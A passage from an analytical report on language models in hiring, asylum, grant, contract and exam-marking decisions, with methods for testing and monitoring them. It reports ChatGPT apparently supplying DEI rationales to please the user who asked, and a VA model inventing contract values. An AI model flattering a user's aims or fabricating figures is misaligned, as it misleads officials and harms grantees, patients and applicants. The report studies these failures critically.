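Talenteria has changed its product since the tests and now uses models from the GPT-5 family, draws more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override the score. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own model. An employer's trial can therefore go out of date as quickly as the charity's did, and different versions may score two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart.

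How much a variable score matters depends on how the recruiter uses it. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that employers struggled to combine efficient tools with meaningful human involvement in every decision, most noticeably when they rejected candidates.

### Job interviews led by an AI voice

The most favourable evidence from real hiring comes from a system that gathers information and leaves the decision to a person. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company's voice agent interviewed applicants by phone using a language model, speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and it followed the same guide as the company's recruiters.

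The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. Recruiters interviewed the first group, the voice agent interviewed the second, and applicants in the third chose between a recruiter and the agent. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. The table compares the first two groups.

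| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more people still employed after a month. The share of candidates with offers who started work or stayed did not fall, though it probably would have if recruiters had become more lenient and hired weaker candidates. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

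The paper reports that, among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for a month. This gain came from more people starting the job, since about 82% of those who started in each group stayed for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, mistakenly gives the 6% figure for only those who started work.

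Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviews produced more useful information. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. However, recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged, while they judged the AI interviews from recordings and transcripts. Some of the benefit might have come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could also do by having one person interview and another decide.

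The company's recruiters had underestimated the system. Of 173 surveyed, 61% expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality, 48% expected lower retention, and only 15% expected more offers. If the company had relied on their opinion instead of running a trial, it might well have rejected a system that worked better than its existing process. This is rare direct evidence of professionals trusting a language model too little, because their expectations can be compared with a measured result.

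The voice agent also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults spoiled the interviews of another 7%. Among remote applicants who were hired, the AI interviews took place sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 without.

When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. A company that offered both options and compared the results would therefore underestimate the AI.

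The experiment covered one company and one kind of entry-level job with high turnover. The recruiters had no fixed number of vacancies and offered a job to anyone they thought good enough, so offering one applicant a job did not require rejecting another. The company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended. The results support using a language model to collect information for recruiters, but the experiment did not test letting the model make the hiring decision as well.

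### Summaries of asylum interviews

An official who decides asylum claims may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a tool that uses a language model to summarise these transcripts. Officials with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

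Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could see it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed these from the trial. At that rate, 10,000 cases would produce about 900 faulty summaries.

The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar share were sound in both groups, so it concluded that the tool had not affected their quality. But the officials never worked with the summaries that the specialists had removed, so the trial can't show whether officials would have noticed the faults. The checks may also have made the time saving look larger. If long or confusing interviews were more likely to produce faulty summaries, the specialists removed difficult cases from one group and left similar cases in the other. The 23 minutes also exclude the time the specialists spent checking.

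None of the 11 officials interviewed after the trial thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people don't always notice when advice affects them. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, even participants who called the AI's advice unimportant sometimes followed it.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left this out to keep the trial simple, but some officials said the omission limited the time they saved. It also makes a summary harder to check, because an official who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said they contained the right amount of information.

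A second tool, which searches and summarises official information about applicants' home countries, saved an average of 37 minutes per case. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2025) said that all asylum decision-makers had access to it by November 2025 and that the Home Office planned to roll out the summary tool fully in the new year.

The Home Office maintains that neither tool replaces any part of the decision. Critics doubt that the tools are so separate from it. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that both tools write new text for the official to consider rather than just organising the original material. An official who makes the final decision can still be misled if the summary omits a threat the applicant described. Rereading the whole transcript would prevent that, but it would also take up much of the time saved.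 SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses the tools on their cases, which makes it hard for them to point out such an omission.

### Limited access and unknown merit

Each of these studies depended on what somebody was willing to reveal. The Home Office evaluated its own tool. pymetrics shared its records with researchers under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block their findings. The agreement also required the researchers to delete the data when their access ended in December 2025, so nobody else can recheck the results without the company's help. Vendors with something to hide have less reason to make such an agreement, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage others from sharing data. Privacy International needed no vendor's permission to test the platforms,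 but it could not see how real employers had set them up or what happened to real applicants.

Full access would not solve the selective labels problem, because neither the pymetrics records nor the experiment in the Philippines shows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. The problem is even harder in asylum cases. A quality check can establish whether an official followed the rules and used the evidence properly, but the Home Office will rarely learn whether someone it refused was telling the truth about the danger in their home country.

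## Documented cases: grants, contracts, benefits and exam marks

US officials used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants, and a court later forced them to hand over their prompts, spreadsheets and emails. These documents are the most detailed public record of a government using a language model for consequential decisions. Journalists and a schoolteacher brought other cases to light, but the records of those cases are less detailed.

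### Humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums, libraries and archives. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs the termination process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

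NEH grants normally go through panels of outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only "a couple" of terminated grants in his roughly two decades there. In those cases, the recipient had broken the terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and a few related subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had reviewed humanities projects or administered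 grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about twenty words. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, says he submitted 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026).

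Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the spreadsheet's short descriptions thorough. They relied on summaries and on the model's interpretation of a vague term, both of which are easy mistakes to make with a language model.

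Many of the answers made little sense. These are some of the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI, with the reasons it gave:

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building and waste codes | It shows how the industry influenced city officials |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
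| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digitising Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Digitising old medical books that have flaps to lift | It promotes inclusivity in digitisation |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of students preparing for health careers |

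The plastics answer simply ended with the tag "#DEI", without naming any connection.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please the user. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any project about people and their past relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion on a generous reading, and a twenty-word answer has no room to say that the connection is remote. Someone could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and a scale from "unrelated" to "main subject".

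Other answers were correct by Fox's standards, and the court objected to the standards themselves. ChatGPT linked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, to DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race". He also defended the DEI label on a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's only reason for linking a project to DEI was that it concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

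Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff's ratings in lists with a yes-or-no column for DEI and another for the "DEI Rationale". According to ACLS, he marked every grant that NEH staff had flagged as a risk as involving DEI, which turned cautious ratings from people who knew the agency's work into a plain yes. DOGE labelled 1,057 of the terminated grants as related to DEI. That total probably includes grants flagged by staff as well as by ChatGPT, so it can't be taken as the number that ChatGPT flagged.

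### The chairman who objected

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. He still saw that some were weak. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

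When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the entries, he said the one about the books with flaps mischaracterised the grant. He also said he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

McDonald caught errors by reading the output, even though nobody had warned him where it came from. He then deferred to two officials who, in Judge McMahon's view, had no legal power over the grants. Experiments on automation bias would not have predicted this failure, because he was deferring to people rather than to the machine. The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon rejected this because the emails contradicted it.

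Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April, from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version of the letter told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and that NEH was redirecting its funding to further the President's agenda. It gave no reason specific to the project. A museum that received this letter could not reply that its whale skeleton had nothing to do with DEI, because it had no way of knowing that anyone had asked ChatGPT about it. (ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibit.)

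Even the lawsuit was slow to reveal how the government had used ChatGPT. The government first produced 27 documents, which it presented as the full record, and none described this use. McMahon ordered a wider search in December 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* dates the next release, of about 3,700 documents, to January 2026. These included the first material on the use of ChatGPT, nine months after the terminations. An ordinary applicant who suspects that a model misread a file has little chance of obtaining such records.

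### Responsibility for ChatGPT's answers

The government argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this distinction because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases and then blames the software. DOGE's staff had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with its reasoning.

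She found the terminations unlawful on three grounds. DOGE had no authority from Congress to end the grants. Ending them because of their perceived link to DEI or to the Biden administration violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Choosing which grants to end by race, religion, sex and similar traits violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

None of these grounds depends on how accurate ChatGPT was. The government argued that the court would have to check whether each grant's label was right, but McMahon replied that this did not matter, because the label was enough to mark a grant for termination. A better model would not have produced the embarrassing explanations about the Dutch house and the Roman laws, but the terminations would still have been illegal. By the same reasoning, the ruling does not forbid agencies to use language models. If an agency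 had authority over its grants and asked a model a lawful question, a court would face different issues, such as whether the agency had considered each case properly.

The ruling orders the government to withdraw the termination notices, tell the grantees, and not reassign the money on the basis of the cancellations. It does not order immediate payment, which may require a separate claim in another court. By the end of June 2026 the agency had offered to reinstate grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026).

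The government appealed on 6 July to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 5 August McMahon ordered 2.5% of the grant money held back in case the grantees' lawyers are awarded a share as fees. The lawyers had asked for 15%. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. A separate appeal by the scholarly associations, described in ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), concerns closed NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants.

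The appeals court could reverse some or all of the legal conclusions. It is much less likely to change what is known about the use of ChatGPT, because the prompt and the answers are in the government's spreadsheets and Fox described under oath how he had used them.

Scholars whose grants are reinstated can recover the money, but not the year they set aside for a book. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost a research fellowship that depended on $30,000 from NEH. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her grant, which the government cancelled three months into the year. A court order in the summer of 2025 stopped the government from giving the money to anyone else, but grantees were still without it when McMahon ruled in May 2026.

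### Misplaced trust in ChatGPT, or a wish to cancel everything?

DOGE cancelled most grants even when they lacked the DEI label, which suggests that officials' excessive trust in a chatbot was not the main cause. McMahon reports that DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried the DEI label, about 420 did not. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be kept, so the 40 that survived must also have lacked the label. That makes about 460 grants without the label, of which DOGE cancelled 91%.

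These counts come from different lists and may not match exactly, but even if only 1,400 grants were cancelled, the share would be about 90%. Being cleared of any connection to DEI therefore gave a grant little protection. For example, if ChatGPT had wrongly flagged 200 grants, correct answers would have saved only about 17 of them, assuming DOGE treated them like the other unlabelled grants.

On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It had 1,295 entries and about $322 million that he thought could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate" as far as possible. Wolfson said the DOGE staffers had made clear that they were also targeting grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Cavanaugh told a lawyer that cutting the federal deficit mattered more than the income people had lost, according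 to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

Fox's testimony suggests why he would use ChatGPT even if the aim was to cancel nearly every grant. He used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking for reasons rather than a verdict. Writing those reasons by hand, at ten minutes for each of the 1,162 descriptions, would have taken one person about five weeks of full-time work. DOGE finished the whole exercise in three weeks. The model made it easy to attach an individual explanation to a decision that nobody had made individually. Someone who saw the finished spreadsheet without knowing its origin could have mistaken it for the result of a careful review.

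Misjudgment still played some part. Fox did not know what ChatGPT meant by DEI, yet he accepted its answers, including ones that made DOGE look foolish in court. The men kept a few projects, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, so they cared about the content of at least some grants. ACLS attributes the list of grants to keep to McDonald and Wolfson, which suggests that the agency's leaders saved a handful. But on balance, misjudgment explains the strange reasons given for the cancellations better than it explains the cancellations themselves. Showing Fox a measured error rate would probably have changed little, because he was not using ChatGPT to find out which grants deserved to be kept.

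### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Accuracy seems to have mattered more in another DOGE project, which searched for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. ProPublica published an investigation by Roberts, Coleman and Umansky in June 2025, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, and a companion article on the prompts.

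Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote a program that asked a language model which contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages at most. Government contracts often open with standard clauses and forms, so the model could easily miss the part that described the work.

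Under its instructions, the model had to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but it was left to judge what counted as support. That is easy to judge for a nurse at a bedside but harder for a contract to maintain a laboratory machine, because a patient may depend on the machine's results without ever seeing it. A model that has read three pages of a contract and has no information about the hospital has too little to go on to decide well.

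The model also generated false contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The values did not need to come from a language model, since a department that pays its contractors has the amounts in its own records. An official who sorted the list by value to find the biggest savings would have been relying on false figures.

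The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Officials may have cancelled these contracts for reasons unrelated to the program.

Lavingia acknowledged that the program made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. He also said that people reviewed the contracts it flagged. The reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes if they read the full contracts and asked the hospitals, but very few if they saw only the model's summary and an invented value of $34 million. Lavingia's statement doesn't establish which they did, or whether anyone looked for wasteful contracts that the model had failed to flag.

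The errors became public because outsiders could read the code. In the NEH case, the prompt was only a few lines long, but outsiders needed a lawsuit to see it.

### Medicare's prior authorization pilot

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing prior authorization for selected services in six states. Prior authorization means that an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it, which could delay or deny care. The pilot, called WISeR, covers services such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Private companies review the requests with the help of software.

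The pilot run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services should not be counted as a documented failure of a language model. When the agency announced the pilot in 2025, it referred to artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. Those terms cover both a language model that reads a doctor's notes and a conventional program that checks codes against a list of rules.

In response to worries about automated denials, the agency says that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision when a request fails to meet Medicare's coverage rules. Lavingia gave the same kind of assurance about contracts. The value of the agency's assurance depends on how long clinicians spend on each request and whether they see the full medical record.

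The companies also earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent. Like the lenders discussed earlier, they therefore have more reason to notice a wrongful approval than a wrongful denial.

### Essay scores in Massachusetts

The clearest case of an error that people caught and fixed comes from the MCAS, the statewide school exams in Massachusetts, which use automated essay scoring. The scoring program learns from essays that people have already marked. Some language models and older scoring software both work this way, so the case is evidence about automated marking in general.

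In the summer of 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell compared her pupils' essays with their preliminary scores and saw that they did not match. Her district looked into the mismatch and alerted the state. The testing contractor, Cognia, then found that about 1,400 essays across 145 districts had received wrong scores, NBC10 Boston reported. Cognia attributed the errors to a temporary technical problem and rescored the essays.

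The state had about 750,000 essays to score, so the fault affected roughly 0.2% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often the program, when working as designed, gave an essay a mark that a good teacher would dispute. The program's accuracy was therefore not necessarily 99.8%, which would be excellent for any marker, human or automated. Controlled studies of language models have found far more disagreement than 0.2%.

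People checked about one in ten of the automatically scored essays. If the scoring errors were spread evenly, about 140 of the affected essays should have been in that sample, so it is surprising that a teacher reported the problem rather than one of these readers. The fault may have arisen after the checks, or the readers may have treated the mismatches as ordinary disagreement. Human markers commonly differ by a mark or two, so about 140 mismatches among some 75,000 checked essays would be easy to overlook.

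Unlike those readers, the teacher knew the pupils. A score that looks plausible for an anonymous essay can look clearly wrong to someone who has read the child's work all year. She also saw the scores while they were preliminary, which gave the contractor time to correct them, whereas the NEH grantees got their letters after the decision had taken effect.

### How often such failures occur

Each of these failures became public because somebody could see both the decision and the evidence behind it. Grantees had lawyers and a judge who insisted on the documents, reporters had Lavingia's code, and a teacher had the essays. A job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects usually can't see the score or the other applications. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from public bodies, which have to answer to courts, reporters and parents. Private employers may have fewer failures or may only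 be better able to hide them, and these cases don't show which.

Nobody can calculate an overall failure rate from these cases. The federal inventory of AI uses doesn't give a reliable total to divide by, because it may not include a staffer who pastes descriptions into ChatGPT, and nobody has counted the failures that went unnoticed. Only the Massachusetts case has a usable denominator, and it covers a single fault in a single year.

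The documented cases also leave out successes. If a language model helped an agency approve 10,000 eligible claimants whom tired clerks would have turned down, no one would sue, and reporters would have little to investigate. The trial of AI interviews in the Philippines shows that these systems can work, but a reader who knew only the cases above would conclude that they are hopeless.

It is also hard to tell from a single case what the model contributed. DOGE had a list of nearly 1,300 grants to claw back before Fox's ChatGPT exercise was complete, and it might have ended most of them with a keyword search alone. Measuring the model's effect would require comparing similar decisions made with and without it, which an agency in a hurry to make cuts is unlikely to do.

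## What testing, monitoring, audits and appeals can catch

An operator can measure how often its own system goes wrong, which it can't learn from failures at other agencies. It can do some of this measuring before the system decides any cases, although every check misses some kinds of errors and takes staff time.

### A labelled sample of the operator's own cases

To build a labelled sample, experienced staff decide a few hundred past cases without seeing the model's answers. The operator then runs the model on the same cases and counts the differences. This catches common mistakes in the operator's own files, such as those caused by a lost column, an ambiguous term or a badly placed threshold. It can miss rare mistakes, though a larger sample is more likely to include them.

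Suppose the model gets all 300 test cases right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 22%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. A 1% error rate would mean about 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases.

| Cases tested | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
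|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100 |

An operator who tries ten applications, gets ten sensible answers and goes live has ruled out only error rates above 26%.

A random sample may also contain too few of the cases that matter most. The hypothetical benefits agency's model denies 12.6% of claims, so 300 random claims would include about 38 denials. Even if all 38 were right, up to 7.6% of the model's denials could be wrong. The agency would learn more by running the model on a large batch and then having staff label 300 of its denials and 300 of its approvals.

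At 20 minutes a case, labelling 600 cases takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. Having two people label each case doubles the time but shows how often staff disagree with each other. An operator needs that figure to tell whether a model that disagrees with staff on 5% of cases is doing badly.

Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. If a new form or a new group of claimants appears, the old result may no longer hold. The operator should also repeat the test after any change of model, instruction or effort setting, which takes little work because the labels already exist. But it should keep some labelled cases in reserve, because an instruction rewritten until it passes 300 particular cases may do worse on the next 300.

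Employers can't label past applications this way, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. They can still delete a required qualification from real résumés and count how often the model detects the omission.

### Running the same case again

Running a model several times on the same input can reveal errors without a set of known correct answers. If a model advances an applicant on Monday and rejects the same file on Tuesday, at least one of the decisions is wrong. But a few runs can miss the problem. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, three runs have only a 27% chance of showing a disagreement, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

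*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) extends this idea to testing a single recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model prefers Ana to Ben for a nursing job. The tester first repeats the question, then swaps the order of the names or rewords the question without changing its meaning. If the preference changes in either test, nobody should rely on it. The tester then narrows the question, for example by specifying a night shift, and broadens it to other nursing jobs. A preference that changes only for a night shift is still useful, because the recruiter now knows to find out whether the job is on nights.

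In the study, independent people also tended to agree on the recommendations that survived more of these changes. The link was statistically significant for six of seven models. The test also picked up information that the models' stated confidence did not, so a recruiter could get a warning even when the model reports high confidence.

Agreement among people doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and repeated runs can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Repeated runs therefore supplement a labelled sample but can't replace it. They take little staff time, since software can run them and flag the cases where the answers differ.

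### A trial beside human decisions

In a side-by-side trial, caseworkers decide cases as usual while the model decides the same cases without affecting anyone. Suppose the model and the caseworkers disagree on 80 of 1,000 claims. A senior colleague reviews those 80 without knowing who gave which answer, and agrees with the model on 50 and with the caseworkers on 30. If the colleague is right each time, the model made 20 fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did.

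The other 920 claims don't affect this comparison, because the model and the caseworkers were either both right or both wrong. But if 2% of those answers are wrong, they add about 18 mistakes to the total, and nobody will notice them unless the colleague also checks some of the claims on which the model and the caseworkers agreed.

This trial is the best protection against unjustified distrust, such as most of the surveyed recruiters in the Philippines felt towards AI interviews. But a senior recruiter's opinion of a résumé doesn't measure how well the applicant would do the job. An employer that wants to know about performance has to assign applicants at random and follow them into the job, as that experiment did.

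Staff do all their usual work during a silent trial, so the operator saves nothing until it ends. The trial also can't show how staff will behave once they see the model's advice. In experiments, reviewers missed many wrong recommendations and adopted a biased system's preferences, so the operator should test the reviewers along with the model before relying on them.

### When to pass a case to a person

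Once the system is in use, an operator can have the model abstain on doubtful cases and leave them for review. How much doubt should trigger a review depends on the harm an error would do compared with the effort a review takes.

Let p be the chance that the model is right about a case. If the operator accepts the answer, the average cost is the chance of an error times its cost:

cost of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of an error

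If a person who always gets the answer right reviews the case, the only cost is the review. Passing the case on is therefore cheaper when:

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the operator should send a case for review whenever the model's chance of being right is under 1 − 1/20, or 95%. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked out the trade-off for machines that recognise patterns such as printed letters.

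An agency can set separate review thresholds for denials and approvals. If the harm from a wrongful denial equals the cost of 50 reviews and the harm from a wrongful approval equals the cost of 10, the agency should review denials that are less than 98% likely to be correct and approvals that are less than 90% likely to be correct.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they decide 10% of their cases wrongly, the expected cost of passing a case on is the cost of one review plus 10% of the cost of an error. Review is then worthwhile only when the model is less than 85% likely to be right, rather than less than 95%. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a case, such a reviewer would add cost without adding accuracy. An operator who assumes reviewers are perfect will send them too many cases.

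The rule works only if the confidence figure is calibrated. Suppose an error costs as much as 20 reviews, and the operator accepts 400 answers unchecked because the model labels them "96% sure". If 96% are right, the 16 errors cost as much as 320 reviews, which is less than the cost of checking all 400 answers. If only 80% are right, the 80 errors cost as much as 1,600 reviews, four times the cost of checking everything.

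Models' stated confidence is often too high, so an operator should use the labelled sample to measure how often answers marked "96% sure" are right. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the answers in a confidence band are right, the operator needs 59 labelled cases from that band without a single error.

Abstention can also create a lot of work for reviewers. If 30% of 100,000 cases fall below the threshold and each review takes four minutes, the reviews take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Reviewers still won't see the model's confident mistakes, because those cases are above the threshold.

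### A test of abstention in job interviews

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, November 2026) compared four ways of deciding when to withhold a verdict on an interview answer. Alsayed used GPT-5.4-mini to write answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. Some answers showed the skill being assessed, some showed bad practice, and some left out information an assessor would need. The last group matters because applicants may have a skill they forget to mention.

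The simplest method scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria and passed on those with middling averages. The second classified the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The third also checked that any quotation the model relied on appeared in the answer. The fourth added a stability test, which required three differently worded versions of an answer to get the same verdict.

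The final test had 216 answers. The last two columns apply Chow's reasoning to the results, counting each disagreement with the reference verdict as an error and giving the total loss, measured in reviews.

| Method | Answers decided | Disagreed with reference | Passed on | Total cost if an error costs 5 reviews | Total cost if an error costs 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 154 (71%) | 3 | 62 | 77 | 122 |
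| Evidence classified | 200 (93%) | 9 | 16 | 61 | 196 |
| Evidence and quotations checked | 195 (90%) | 8 | 21 | 61 | 181 |
| Evidence, quotations and stability checked | 184 (85%) | 7 | 32 | 67 | 172 |

The crude scoring method had the lowest disagreement rate, 1.95%, mainly because it decided the fewest answers. It is the cheapest of the four methods if an error costs more than about eight times as much as a review, and the most expensive if an error costs five times as much. A vendor's advertised error rate is incomplete without the share of cases its system decided.

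The stability test withheld 11 more verdicts, only one of which disagreed with the reference. The other ten came from sets in which the model advanced two versions of an answer and was undecided about the third, so the rule withheld them. Those 11 reviews are still worthwhile if preventing one error is worth 20. The test did much better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 verdicts it withheld disagreed with the reference.

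These figures provide little evidence about real hiring. The reference verdicts came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers, no independent person checked them, and Alsayed works for a company in the field he studied. He also wrote the final test's scenarios after seeing the earlier results. The study is more useful for showing what to measure than for supporting any of the four methods.

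### Random review of approvals and denials

Abstention sends low-confidence cases to reviewers, and appeals bring up the cases that claimants dispute. An operator also needs to review a random sample of decisions, because no other check can catch high-confidence mistakes that nobody has complained about.

Suppose the benefits agency rechecks 50 random denials a week. About 14 will normally be wrong, since 29% of the agency's denials are. If a software update doubles the rate at which the model denies eligible claims, the number will rise to about 22. One week like that could be bad luck, but two in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. At 20 minutes a case, the review takes about 17 hours a week.

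Wrong approvals are rarer, at about 1.1% of all approvals, so reviewing 50 random approvals a week would find about one every two weeks. Over a year the agency would find about 30, enough to make a rough estimate of the error rate but not to detect a change quickly. Without this sample, nobody would review approvals, and the agency couldn't tell whether a stricter instruction had reduced overpayments or only added wrongful denials.

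Employers should read some rejected applications for the same reason. They could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below the pass mark, and perhaps hire some of them. This is expensive, but it provides some of the outcome data that rereading applications cannot. Employers should analyse results for each job separately, since pooled figures can hide a disparity.

Whoever does the random review should decide before seeing the model's answer, and the operator should record that answer before any revision. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. After a separate program checked the plans and returned the faulty ones for revision, 88 were valid. An operator who counted only final results would have credited GPT-4 alone with all 88 valid plans, and might then have removed the checking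 program to save money.

### A second model as checker

Many operators can't afford to have people check every case, and some use a second language model instead. In the same block experiment, GPT-4 also judged 100 plans, 45 of which were faulty. It accepted 38 of the faulty plans and rejected the other seven, along with one of the 55 good ones.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much better at spotting errors, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with them in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each restaurant was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The models saw customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and the reviews shown always included one that revealed this.

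The researchers varied the record of the assistant's work and whether each review carried the name of its restaurant. Every checker judged the recommendations with no record, a short summary, a step-by-step account, and a fuller account that included a claim that the assistant had re-examined a particular requirement. The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors on average with every kind of record, including the one with this claim.

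Instead, some of them rejected far more correct work:

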